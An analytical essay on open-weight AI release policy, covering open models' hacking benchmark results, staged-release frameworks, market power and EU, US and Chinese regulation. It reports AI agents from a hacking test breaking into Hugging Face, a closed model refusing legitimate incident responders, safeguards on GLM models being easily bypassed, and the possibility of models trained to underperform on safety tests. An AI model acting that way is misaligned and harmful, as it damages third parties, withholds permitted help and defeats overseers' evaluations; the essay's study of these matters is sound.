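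AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 separate tasks, from beginner to expert level, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a code. On these, Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2, from June 2026, matched closed models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched one released five months earlier. The second was a simulated company network called The Last Ones, where a model has to carry out a 32-step attack by itself. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than a model seven months older that had not been the best of its time, so its lag on long attacks was greater than the headline range.

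The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2 separately and reached a similar result. It judged the model's cyber skills to be similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, while its general abilities trailed by about six months. Agreement between the two institutes makes the estimate more credible, but it still rests on very few models.

The largest recent advance came in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain why Anthropic did not release it generally. They were most concerned that the model could both turn flaws into the building blocks of exploits (code that uses a flaw to attack a system) and combine those building blocks into complete attacks. Anthropic instead gave selected partners access through a programme called Project Glasswing.

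Adding AISI's estimated lag of four to seven months to April 2026 gives a date between August and November for an open model with similar skills. AISI cautions that its estimate does not predict whether open models will repeat the April jump.

Kimi K3 came out at the end of July, before that window, and had some of the skills. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports the model's results on The Last Ones and on ExploitBench, which asks models to develop exploits for 41 real flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. The average ExploitBench score for the leading American models comes from The Decoder.

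| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached on The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76.2% |

K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven. On ExploitBench, K3 never managed to run code of the attacker's choice on the target, which is the most serious outcome, but the leading models did so for about half of the flaws. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these tasks. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards, so a member of the public would get less help from those models than the testers did.

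A one-in-ten success rate is more dangerous when failed attempts go unnoticed. Ten independent attempts would give a 65% chance of at least one success, and someone attacking their own copy of a program can try as often as they like. On a live network, failed attempts may alert the people who run it. The Last Ones has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the two institutes conclude only that K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has initial access.

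On 14 August, Zhipu AI announced GLM-5.3. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether models can find known flaws, ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It trailed both on ExploitBench. Zhipu AI says on its page for *GLM-5.3* that the model more than doubled its predecessor's results on tests of exploitation. The company calls these skills "emergent" and says they developed faster than it expected. But Axios reports that the company specifically trained the model to find flaws by letting it practise, so the improvement was less accidental than "emergent" suggests.

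According to the developer's figures, an open model had reached the frontier at finding known flaws by August, the early end of the projected window, but it still lagged at exploiting them. Reports had already claimed in June that GLM-5.2 was about as good as Mythos at finding bugs; SecureWorld's *Alert* cites tests by the security company Semgrep. But GLM-5.2 got only a third of the way through AISI's simulated attack. A model can be excellent at finding flaws and still fail at the other steps of an attack.

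These three releases are also a real example of the moving baseline. K3 scored only 8 points higher than GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, so its developer could fairly have described its own addition as modest. GLM-5.3 followed a few weeks later, and if Zhipu AI's figures are right, open models' ability to exploit flaws more than doubled in about two months.

### Attackers and defenders

Whether this leads to more harm depends on whether attackers or defenders make better use of it. In the open letter of July 2026, Nvidia and its co-signatories argue that if attackers use advanced AI, defenders need comparably capable models to detect, simulate and respond to attacks. They concede that developers can't control weights once they are released. CrowdStrike, a large cybersecurity company, was among the first to sign.

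Dario Amodei answered a few days later in a statement on Anthropic's website. He agreed with much of the letter and called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. But he rejected the claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thought the opposite was at least as likely. His main example was biology, where a sufficiently capable model might help somebody quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case.

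He also ranked the misuse of models second among his concerns, behind authoritarian governments building the most powerful AI. He thinks that danger is the same whether or not they publish the weights. To deal with misuse, he wants mandatory pre-release tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and says these tests should settle whether open models are riskier.

Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that critics such as David Sacks, a Trump administration adviser, see a risk that safety rules for open models will entrench the largest companies. But Amodei's argument about biology doesn't depend on his company's interests. A better objection is that tests before release would settle only part of the dispute, because they can show what a model can do for an attacker but not how quickly hospitals will update their software or how many people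 will try to misuse the model.

An attack that same month gave the letter's supporters their best example. From 11 to 13 July, AI agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI later found that the agents were probably its own and came from a test of hacking skills. According to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, about 700 of the test's roughly 1,200 agents joined the attack. When Hugging Face's responders asked a closed model for help, it refused, so they turned to the open-weight GLM-5.2.

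The refusal is understandable because an investigator who pastes in malicious code and asks what it does looks much like an attacker who wants to improve it. Kapoor and colleagues had pointed out in 2024 that hosts struggle to tell legitimate security work from misuse. An open model avoids this problem because nobody has to approve the request. It also lets a team under attack keep its records on its own machines. Tse and colleagues list faster incident response among the benefits of open weights.

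The case supports part of the letter's argument. GLM-5.2 was almost certainly weaker than the models behind the attack, but it was still useful. Being allowed to use a model mattered more to the responders than having one as good as the attackers'. But a closed developer could have met the same need by approving Hugging Face for security work in advance.

The law firm Mishcon de Reya takes the incident as evidence against relying on closed models, since no open weights were involved in the attack. The incident does show that a closed laboratory can cause harm with a model it has never published. But OpenAI could contain its agents once it knew what they were doing. If thousands of people had held copies of the same model, no single company could have stopped them all.

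Attackers were interested in GLM-5.2 too. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that within days of the model's release, people on Russian-language hacking forums were discussing how easily they could get around its safeguards. Meanwhile, Graphistry, a company that tests such models, recommended it for serious security work. The forum discussions don't prove that any attacks succeeded. Nobody has yet counted how often either side uses the model, and one investigation is not enough to show that defenders gain more.

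### What decides the balance

Much depends on how quickly defenders can repair a weakness, compared with how much warning they get. In the simplest case,

time exposed = time needed for repairs − head start.

If repairs take less time than the head start, users are never exposed. With a head start of five months, which is within AISI's range, a web browser that updates itself might need only one month, so its users would be safe before an open model could find the flaw. Hospital equipment that takes two years to update would be exposed for 19 months. These repair times are invented, but real ones also differ, so the same release may do no harm to one organisation and a great deal to another.

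The head start helps less against a new virus than against software flaws. Programmers can search for flaws in advance because the flaws are already in the code, but vaccine makers usually can't begin until they know which virus they face, so they can't use most of the warning time. Governments can use it for general protections, such as stockpiling masks or screening orders for synthetic DNA, but these take years to build up. This is why Amodei's argument is stronger for biology than for software, where the letter's signatories have a better case.

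Even in software, finding flaws is now much faster than dealing with them. The public register of flaws that Zhipu AI kept when it announced GLM-5.3 showed 2,436 found and 53 disclosed on 18 August, according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). A disclosed flaw has not necessarily been repaired, and the low number of disclosures may partly reflect the usual practice of keeping flaws secret until a repair is ready. Still, a better model would do little to shorten the backlog if the delay comes from people having to check each report, write the repair and persuade users to install it.

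The danger also depends on how much work defence takes. A defender has to deal with every serious flaw, because an attacker needs only one. Suppose a program has 20 such flaws, and each full search with a model has a 90% chance of finding any given one. If the defender searches once and repairs the flaws it finds, an attacker running the same search afterwards has an 85% chance of finding at least one that remains. If the defender searches three times first, the attacker's chance falls to about 2%.

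The calculation treats the searches as independent, but two searches with the same model tend to miss the same flaws. This helps a defender if the attacker uses that model too, but not if the attacker has a better one. A company with one popular program can easily search it three times and repair each flaw once for all its users. This is much harder for a town council with forty old programs that nobody maintains. The attacker's costs are low in both cases. AISI estimated that an attempt at its simulated network with GLM-5.2 cost about $46, for work that would take an expert 20 hours.

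The order in which people get access also matters. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders first. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, complains that this kept the best model from most defenders just as attackers got a strong open one, which they can run for long periods without anyone watching. He expects a black market in hosting such models. The Next Web similarly argues that restricting a capable model takes it away only from people who follow the rules. That argument, like Krikorian's objection to revoking access, holds only once a comparable open model exists.

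Zhipu AI tried a shorter version of the same idea. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company let vetted security partners work with GLM-5.3 for two weeks before publishing the weights under a permissive licence. It also reports that supporters of openness could point to a developer that took precautions and still published, while OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded by warning about open models whose hacking skills are near the frontier. A good model can help find many software flaws in two weeks, but organisations often take months to install the repairs.

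## What lies between fully open and fully closed?

Zhipu AI's two-week delay is one of several ways to open a model gradually or in part. The differences among them that matter most for concentrated power are whether other companies can sell the model and whether customers can keep it.

| Form of release | What people outside the company get | Can others sell the model? | Can a customer keep it? |
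|---|---|---|---|
| Structured access | Chosen users study or use the model under conditions, without getting the weights | No | No |
| Staged release | Access widens step by step, often ending with the weights | Only after the last step | Only after the last step |
| Download for approved users | Vetted people or organisations get the weights | Only if the developer approves hosts | Yes, if approved |
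| Publication after a delay | Everyone gets the weights once the model is some months old | Yes, but only the older model | Yes, but only the older model |
| Publication of some parts | Test tools, data, safety code or a smaller model | Only the smaller model | Only the smaller model |

Structured access mainly helps outsiders scrutinize a model. Toh and Jain credit the idea to Shevlane, who proposed offering a model's abilities through a controlled interface so that the developer can enforce its rules, monitor use and revoke access. An ordinary API does this too, but Tse and colleagues note that some research on how models work requires direct access to the weights. A developer can give researchers more freedom on machines it controls. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, recommend sandboxes, separate environments where people can experiment with a model without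 holding its weights. But the developer still decides who gets access, and can refuse researchers whose earlier findings embarrassed it.

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, publishing four versions of increasing size between February and November. A staged release is useful only if someone checks for problems after each stage and the developer is willing to stop.

Özcan and colleagues suggest letting credentialed researchers download frontier models that are too risky to publish but clearly useful to science. Medical databases such as UK Biobank and dbGaP, an American archive of genetic studies, already require scientists to apply for data and meet security rules. A university with an approved copy of a model can fine-tune it, and the developer can't cut the university off as easily as it could an API customer, although the contract may require the university to delete its copy.

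Every extra copy of the weights can leak, though, as Meta's first Llama model did. If each approved organisation has a 1% chance of leaking the weights in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% with ten organisations and 87% with two hundred. A developer can probably keep the weights private only by approving very few organisations, which does little to spread power.

How much a delayed release matters depends on why people want the model. A hospital that fears losing access can rely on a year-old model if that model works well enough. Customers bargaining with a closed developer have only whatever older model is freely available as an alternative. An opposition party facing a government with the newest AI may get no help from a year-old model.

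Publishing test tools or training data lets outsiders check some of a developer's claims, and free safety filters save small companies the cost of writing their own. None of these lets anyone run the frontier model. Releasing a smaller model gives outsiders more, because they can host, adapt and keep it. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Zhipu AI published GLM-5.3 Flash, which has 320 billion weights compared with 753 billion in GLM-5.3, under the permissive MIT licence.

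Developers can also share a model's work without sharing the model. Axios reports that Zhipu AI offers to use a GLM model to search open-source projects for flaws at their maintainers' request. A closed developer could do the same. That would protect people who use the software, but the maintainers would depend on the developer for each new search.

### A framework with three zones

In November 2026, Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Zhipu AI, which also calls itself Z.AI, published a method for choosing between these forms. This is the framework by Tse and colleagues, of whom five work at Concordia AI and three at Zhipu AI. It covers only open-weight models near the frontier, and asks developers to consider four things:

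- **Deployment environment:** where people will run the model, and under what rules and oversight.
- **Threat source:** who or what could cause harm with it, from ordinary users with ready-made tricks to groups with resources like the developer's own.
- **Enabling capability:** what the weights make possible once a skilled group has retrained them.
- **Societal resilience:** how well a society can withstand the harm and recover from it.

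The first three determine how much risk a release creates, and resilience determines how much of it society can absorb. A release crosses the threshold when

risk from environment, threats and capability > risk that society can absorb.

Tse and colleagues want one overall judgement rather than a separate test for each item, and they don't assign numbers to the inequality. An unacceptable model could become acceptable once hospitals have repaired their software.

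The threshold is lower for open models partly because the host loses its controls, but an open release also reaches every kind of user at once. One professional team can remove the safeguards and republish the result for everybody, so ordinary users don't need the skill to do it themselves.

An invented example shows how large the difference could be. Suppose 100 people try to misuse a hosted model, the host stops half of them, and the model gives each of the others a 40% chance of success. The result is 100 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 20 successful attacks. If the developer publishes the weights, no host stops anyone, and perhaps 200 people try because they can do so in private. To keep the number of successes at 20, each person's chance would have to be 10%, so a 40% limit for hosted models would correspond to a 10% limit for open ones. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that thresholds for open models could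 rise over time if their users become good at spotting threats together.

The framework sorts models into three zones:

| Zone | Risk | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even after somebody removes the safeguards | Publishes the weights with documentation, and watches for reports of harm |
| Yellow | Tolerable only with precautions | Uses staged release, structured access, approved downloads or a hosted service |
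| Red | Unacceptable | Suspends or postpones the release and evaluates the model again |

For a hosted model, yellow means extra safeguards, such as checking who the customers are and filtering their requests. Most of these stop working once the weights are public, so for an open model yellow means delaying the release or limiting who gets the weights. If a published model turns out to belong in the red zone, the developer can't withdraw it, and other people have to limit the damage.

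Tse and colleagues leave out the danger of humans losing control of AI systems because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse. The attack on Hugging Face gives some reason to doubt this, since OpenAI could contain its agents only because it was running them itself.

### What happened in GLM-5.3's two weeks

The framework's practical example of a staged release is GLM-5.3. Zhipu AI announced the model on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights because of its hacking capabilities. Security partners got access first, then other users, and the weights appeared on Hugging Face on 28 August, according to the German site KIberblick's *GLM-5.3*.

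Zhipu AI is describing its own model here. The framework states that the company published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations, but it cites a company post from 14 August, two weeks before publication, which could at most promise that the evaluations would be completed. The framework also doesn't specify which zone GLM-5.3 belonged in.

Irregular, a security company, later tested the officially released version of GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that the model refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. In a similar but not identical test, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten.

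The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that the American standards agency NIST put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the leading American models. It also reports that Anthropic, a competitor, found that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Anthropic's own restricted Mythos model. Anthropic also found that fairly simple techniques got around the safeguards.

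If GLM-5.3 was in the yellow zone on 14 August, something should have changed by 28 August to make it green. The safeguards are an unlikely explanation, given what Irregular and Anthropic found. The security partners may have repaired the most dangerous flaws, which would have made society a little more resilient, but outsiders can't tell how many. Before the tests were over, Zhipu AI had also announced how long the delay would be. A staged release with a fixed date for the last step gives defenders a head start, but it works as a test only if the company is willing to postpone that step.

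The licence also restricts large hosts. Nearly everyone may run, change and sell the model, but a company that sells access to models and has, with its affiliates, more than $10 billion in revenue over twelve months must first pass a security review, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. Zhipu AI decides what the review involves, so it can keep Amazon, Microsoft and Google from selling the model, while many smaller hosts can still compete on price. This is an odd safety measure because it exempts small hosts, which have the fewest staff to catch misuse. Large hosts do reach the most people, which is a safety reason to review them, but the rule would make more sense as a way to bargain with the large clouds.

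### Judging a model that is six months behind

Suppose a company finishes a model in December that is about as capable as the best closed model of the previous June, and wants to publish the weights. Under the framework, the required testing depends on how the model compares with the closed frontier. A model beyond the frontier needs the most intensive tests and an outside audit, a model at the frontier needs standard tests, and a model well below it needs only simplified ones.

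Whether six months behind counts as "well below" depends on the test. GLM-5.3 was slightly ahead of the best closed models at finding known flaws. But on ExploitGym, a set of 869 tasks that involve exploiting flaws, it solved 130 within six hours, compared with 247 and 293 for the two best closed models, according to Zhipu AI's page for *GLM-5.3*. A company could honestly describe such a model as level with the frontier or well behind it, and it would have much less work to do if it chose the second description.

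The company then has to estimate how much a skilled group could improve the model. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, whose weights were already public, so its much better results at exploiting flaws came from further training alone. Tse and colleagues want developers to consider groups with resources comparable to the developer's own. By that standard, its developer should have treated GLM-5.2 in June as roughly as skilled as GLM-5.3.

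Few attackers could have done that training, and some who could, such as a large state, may already have good models of their own. A reviewer who expects only small criminal teams to alter the December model might call it green, but one who expects somebody to do the expensive training and republish the result would call it yellow or worse. Testing the model can't settle this disagreement because it is about what attackers will do.

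Resilience is even harder to judge. Defenders have had six months with a closed model of the same quality, if its developer let them use it. Browsers will mostly be safe by December, but some hospital equipment won't be. Tse and colleagues refer to the resilience of "the receiving society", but a downloadable model reaches every society at once. If the model has to be safe for the least prepared country, hardly any model near the frontier will be green. If the company considers only its own country, people elsewhere bear much of the risk.

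The answer may also differ by subject. The model could be green for hacking and yellow for biology. Since all its knowledge is in the same file, the stricter rating has to apply to the whole release unless the developer can leave the biology out. Tse and colleagues accept that people will reach different conclusions about the same model because they tolerate different amounts of risk. The framework is still useful because a company using it has to state its assumptions, which other people can then dispute.

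### Stricter tiers

Toh and Jain leave less to judgement. They propose three tiers, named after what people use the models for. Models for learning would be open to everyone, with limited abilities. Models for exploration, meaning research and development, would come with registration and other controls that tighten as the models become more capable. The weights of full frontier models would never be public, and only vetted organisations could use them, with logs of everything they did. The strictest result on any of four scales decides the tier:

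tier = max(capability, autonomy, consequences in its field, use and safety).

A good result on one scale can't make up for a bad one on another. For instance, a company can't get a very capable model into the learning tier by calling it educational.

The December model would probably score high on autonomy, which Toh and Jain rate from 0, for a model that only answers questions, to 4, for one that can acquire resources or create other agents. Level 3 means working for extended periods with authority to act, which good programming models now do. That score pushes a model towards the frontier tier even if its other abilities are modest, so the rule would close many open models that have recently become good enough to compete for valuable work. The rule is also hard to apply to weights, because much of a model's autonomy comes from the software around it, which anyone can add later.

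It isn't entirely clear whether a model could ever leave the frontier tier. Toh and Jain describe the tier as "at or near the frontier", so a model would drop out as better ones appeared. But they also want tests of dangerous abilities to count most in drawing the line, and a model that can help make a weapon in 2026 can still do so in 2030, which would be a reason to keep it in the tier.

Özcan and colleagues also propose tiers, but focus on the burden of proof. They want developers to open a model only when there is credible evidence that they can effectively mitigate its risks. Most current models could stay open, while the riskiest useful ones would go to approved researchers. Since nobody yet knows how to make safeguards last after release, a developer would struggle to prove that the December model is safe enough to publish. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that some future models may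 not fit any safe tier, which would leave most of the world without them, but think this may still be the safest course.

### Who gets to say no?

All these schemes give somebody the power to refuse access. In AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), Ben Brooks objects that OpenAI and Meta were both settling on releasing open models behind the frontier while keeping their frontier models closed. If the best models become essential, he argues, small businesses and public agencies will have to "rent their digital plows from a handful of companies" and won't be able to inspect or change the models. He wants the law to permit powerful open models unless there is solid evidence of a risk that nobody can reduce more cheaply. He points out that banks can also prevent harm by blocking suspicious payments, as can companies that control the ingredients of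 weapons.

Brooks wrote in August 2025 that even the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages. The results of 2026 make that claim harder to defend for hacking, but his worry about dependence doesn't rely on it. He and Özcan and colleagues disagree largely about what to do when nobody knows how dangerous a model is. If the public has to wait for proof of harm, it may come too late, but requiring developers to prove safety with methods that don't exist yet amounts to a ban.

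Truthout's *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* compares the July 2026 letter in favour of open weights with *Pacing the Frontier*, which employees of frontier AI companies organised four days later. The second letter, signed by more than 1,300 people, asked the US government to support an international effort to slow development. Truthout argues that the two letters together point to a two-tier order, in which adaptable models spread through the economy while a few companies own the strongest systems and help write the rules for them. Truthout also doubts that full openness would be enough, since the public would still have no say over the data centres or over how employers and governments use AI.

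A company that withholds a model's weights because it considers the model too dangerous for others can usually still use it to write software, do research and build the next model. Stricter rules against publishing increase this advantage. Toh and Jain partly address the problem with a ceiling on capability, above which nobody should build or use a system.

The framework by Tse and colleagues could also give more power to the sites that distribute models. Because developers lose control of a model once they publish it, the framework relies on sites such as Hugging Face, GitHub and ModelScope to check who users are and monitor what they do. Nvidia is buying Hugging Face, Microsoft owns GitHub and Alibaba runs ModelScope. If these sites decided who could download a model, the decision would still belong to companies that sell chips, cloud services or models of their own.

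People who otherwise disagree support having independent bodies test both open and closed models. Brooks would accept mandatory outside evaluations before release, along with a documented explanation of each release decision. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants mandatory tests, and Toh and Jain want independent evaluators to assign the tiers. Independent testing would stop a company from being the only judge of its own model, or of whether a rival's is too dangerous. But if open models are allowed less risk than closed ones, they will fail the same tests more often, so equal testing won't produce equal access. Tests for misuse also don't measure how much power a closed model gives the company that owns it.

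Published thresholds would make it harder for a company to cite vague dangers when its real reason for keeping a model closed is money. They would also let a small developer know, before it spends anything on training, what standard its model has to meet. But it is hard to find a test reliable enough to base a threshold on. When Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them, the model had often seen the original code in training. Recalled code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. A model could therefore fail a safety threshold partly because it had memorised the test material. A developer that knew the test could also train a dangerous model to do badly on it and so pass.

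A restriction could also expire on a fixed date unless somebody gives evidence for extending it. Zhipu AI's delay worked roughly like this, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register for their strongest hacking models, with no end date. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* draws the same contrast. An expiry date suits software better than biology, where defenders can make less use of the time. It also permits publication without requiring it, so it spreads power only if some developer wants to publish.

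The length of the restriction matters for power as well as safety. In the earlier example, a company that spent $3 billion on a closed model and earned $500 million a month needed a six-month lead to break even. If a rule kept all comparable open models off the market for a year, the company would earn $6 billion and profit by $3 billion. It would have a strong financial reason to argue for an extension, so someone outside the company should judge the evidence.

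## How do governments treat open models?

A government could be the outsider who judges the evidence, but governments also want their companies to lead in AI and want to use the models themselves. The European Union, the United States and China all officially encourage open models, and they differ mainly in what they ask of the most capable ones.

APEC (2026), a forum of 21 Pacific economies that includes the United States and China, adopted a ministerial statement in Chengdu on 23 July 2026. CADE's *APEC adopts regional AI agenda focused on connectivity, skills, and trusted AI* reports that the statement supports trusted open-source AI with appropriate security safeguards. A day later, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported that the American and Chinese governments had both signalled plans to rein in open-weight models. The APEC statement is vague enough to fit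 almost any policy, so the details of each country's rules matter more.

### The European Union's threshold

The EU's AI Act applies to anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever they are based. The developer must write technical documentation for regulators, inform companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. The first two duties do not apply to a model with a free and open-source licence if its weights, architecture and instructions for use are public. Its developer must still have a copyright policy and publish the summary, since published weights reveal little about the data.

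Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a model does not qualify for this exemption if its licence restricts commercial use or caps the number of users. Kimi K3 and Muse Spark Open would therefore not qualify, because their licences require some companies to seek separate terms. This is a sensible rule for limiting concentration, because it reserves the exemption for developers who give up the power to stop competitors from using their models.

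The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can also designate smaller models, and a developer can argue that a larger one is safe. Developers of these models must test them, including by attacking them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Open models are included because, according to the Act's preamble, the requirements may be harder to meet after release. Protection from theft means little once the weights are public, but testing is most useful just before publication, when the developer can still decide not to release the model.

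By the rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token, counting only the weights that K3 uses for each token, it crosses the threshold if

6 × (104 × 10⁹) × tokens > 10²⁵,

which means more than about 16 trillion tokens. The earlier Kimi K2 learned from 15.5 trillion, so K3 is very probably above the line. Apertus, at about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, is below it.

At $2.50 an hour for each chip, reaching the threshold of 10²⁵ operations costs about $17 million. If the required tests cost $3 million (an invented figure), they would add almost 18% to the bill of a developer just over the threshold, but only 0.1% for one spending $3 billion. So the threshold spares universities and small companies, but the tests add the largest percentage to the costs of newcomers who are close to challenging the leaders.

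The Act does less about altered models. Under the guidelines, someone who adapts a model takes on the duties of a developer only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. This helps small companies that fine-tune models for their customers. But removing a model's refusals takes far less than that, so nobody has to test the altered version that might do the most harm, although the original developer has to anticipate such changes.

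Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Collecting a fine from a company with no business in Europe would be difficult. A foreign developer can also use its licence to exclude Europeans, as Meta did with some versions of Llama. Under the guidelines, a company that then builds such a model into a product for the European market takes over the developer's duties, so a European startup could be responsible for a model it did not train. The EU's Open Source Strategy of June 2026 is policy, not law, and does not change any of these duties.

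### American encouragement, and who gets tested

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the president, concluded that the evidence did not justify restricting open weights. It recommended that the government collect evidence, watch for signs of danger and prepare to act. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration placed export controls on the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but exempted published weights. The Trump administration never enforced the rule. It formally rescinded the rule in November 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

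The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 was more enthusiastic about open models. It argued that they could become global standards, let developers decide whether to publish their models, and promised startups and academics better access to computing power. That access would do more to reduce concentration than praise for open models, because a lack of computing power keeps more people out of AI development than any American law on openness does.

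In June 2026 the White House issued an executive order asking developers to give the government early access to their models. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that members of both parties in the House published a draft bill two days later. The bill would give CAISI, the government's testing centre, $100 million a year for three years and require large frontier developers to report critical safety incidents.

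Tech Policy Press published an argument that the government's risk review should include open models. Otherwise, a developer could avoid the review by publishing its model, which can't be reversed. Including open models would mainly affect American developers, though, because Chinese companies have little reason to show unreleased models to the US government. CAISI can test Chinese models once their weights are public, as it did with GLM-5.2, but by then a bad result comes too late to prevent the release.

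The strongest American action against any frontier model was an order against two closed ones, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* notes that nothing about the order appeared in the Federal Register, where the US government publishes its rules. At the G7 summit that month, French President Emmanuel Macron warned that American AI companies would be hurt too if their government could "turn off the switch" from one day to the next.

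In early September 2026, Congress advanced the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race with China* (2026). The bill would promote American open models and require regular public notices about the risks of models from "foreign adversaries". *Geopolitics can't give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*, an editorial in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, calls this a double standard.

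The editorial has a point about safety. A hacker can misuse an American model as easily as an equally capable Chinese one, so warnings based on country of origin are a poor guide to the risk of misuse. Those warnings make more sense for risks that depend on the developer, such as censorship or hidden loyalties. As for concentration, promoting American models might win them more users, but if the weights are free, gaining users does not fund the next base model.

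### What a ban would require

In July 2026 American officials also discussed barring Chinese open-weight models altogether. SiliconANGLE reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government could impose sanctions on the laboratories that make them. A year earlier the Commerce Department had considered putting several of these laboratories on its Entity List, which restricts American dealings with foreign companies. *Where the Weight Lies* (Meyers, Tridgell and Sharma, 2026) considers what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether anyone could implement it.

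To ban an open model, a government would first have to define it. If the ban names a file, changing a single weight produces a different file. If it names a developer, someone must decide whether it covers other people's adaptations. The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* asks what would happen to an American company that runs a Chinese model on its own servers, to a model that an American startup has improved, or to a later version hosted in Europe. Distillation makes the question harder still, because a new model can be trained on the original's outputs without containing any of its weights. The companies that signed the July letter in favour of open weights concede that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse" (copy hosted by Microsoft, 2026).

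It is also unclear which law would work. The Entity List mainly limits what people may send to a listed company, whereas someone who downloads a model receives it from the company. Sanctions law exempts "informational materials" such as books and films, but it is unsettled whether model weights qualify. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, says that weights may or may not be speech under the American constitution, and recommends that any licensing system include protections for speech regardless.

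The closest precedent is probably Kaspersky, a Russian maker of antivirus software. In June 2024 the Commerce Department banned the company from selling its products in the United States and, from the end of September, from updating them. It did not penalise people who kept using the software, and didn't need to, because antivirus software that can't recognise new viruses soon becomes useless. A downloaded model keeps working without updates, so the same ban would do much less.

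Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Tech Policy Press), argues that export controls can still work after a model's weights are published, but only at the right chokepoints. The article names two that a US ban can reach: sites such as Hugging Face, where most people get weights, and the large cloud companies whose machines they rent to run them.

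How well a ban on hosting works depends on the size of the model. Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes take about three and a half hours to download over a fast connection of one gigabit a second, but running the model normally takes two servers full of AI chips. Few people own those, so a ban would put K3 out of reach of most Americans even if they had the file. It would do almost nothing to limit a model that runs on a laptop, and nothing to stop attackers in other countries from using open models against American targets.

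An American ban on Chinese models would affect law-abiding people most. Suppose 1,000 American companies and 10 American criminals use a Chinese model, and a ban makes 950 of the companies and two of the criminals stop. The ban could still be worth it if either of those two criminals might have started an epidemic, but hardly if they were writing fraudulent emails.

Companies that use Chinese models would also lose bargaining power under a ban. In a 22 July letter described by the Atlantic Council, the startup investor Y Combinator and 178 founders and companies cited a survey in which nearly half of the founders surveyed used open-weight models in their products. Without Chinese models, many of them would have to choose between weaker American open models and closed ones, whose developers could then charge more. Brookings makes a similar argument by pointing to American tariffs on Chinese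 electric cars, which it blames for higher prices. The case for banning a model that has failed a test of dangerous abilities is therefore much stronger than the case for banning every model from one country, though even the narrower ban would mostly limit casual use.

### China's registration system

Chinese leaders have made open models part of their foreign policy. The Atlantic Council's *The best AI you can own is Chinese* reports that President Xi Jinping urged other countries in Shanghai on 17 July 2026 to seize the "historic opportunity" of open-source AI. He also welcomed the World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries had founded the day before. Sharma's *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (2026) compares the policy to Huawei's earlier sales of telephone networks. China gives away the weights, sells the products around them, and gains customers who depend on it.

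On 16 October, two Chinese ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the list of those that companies may not export or need a licence to export. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) explains that a licence would be necessary for the weights, source code and architecture of a large model if

- its training took at least 10²⁶ operations,
- it has at least 2 trillion weights, or
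- it ranks among the world's top ten in certain abilities.

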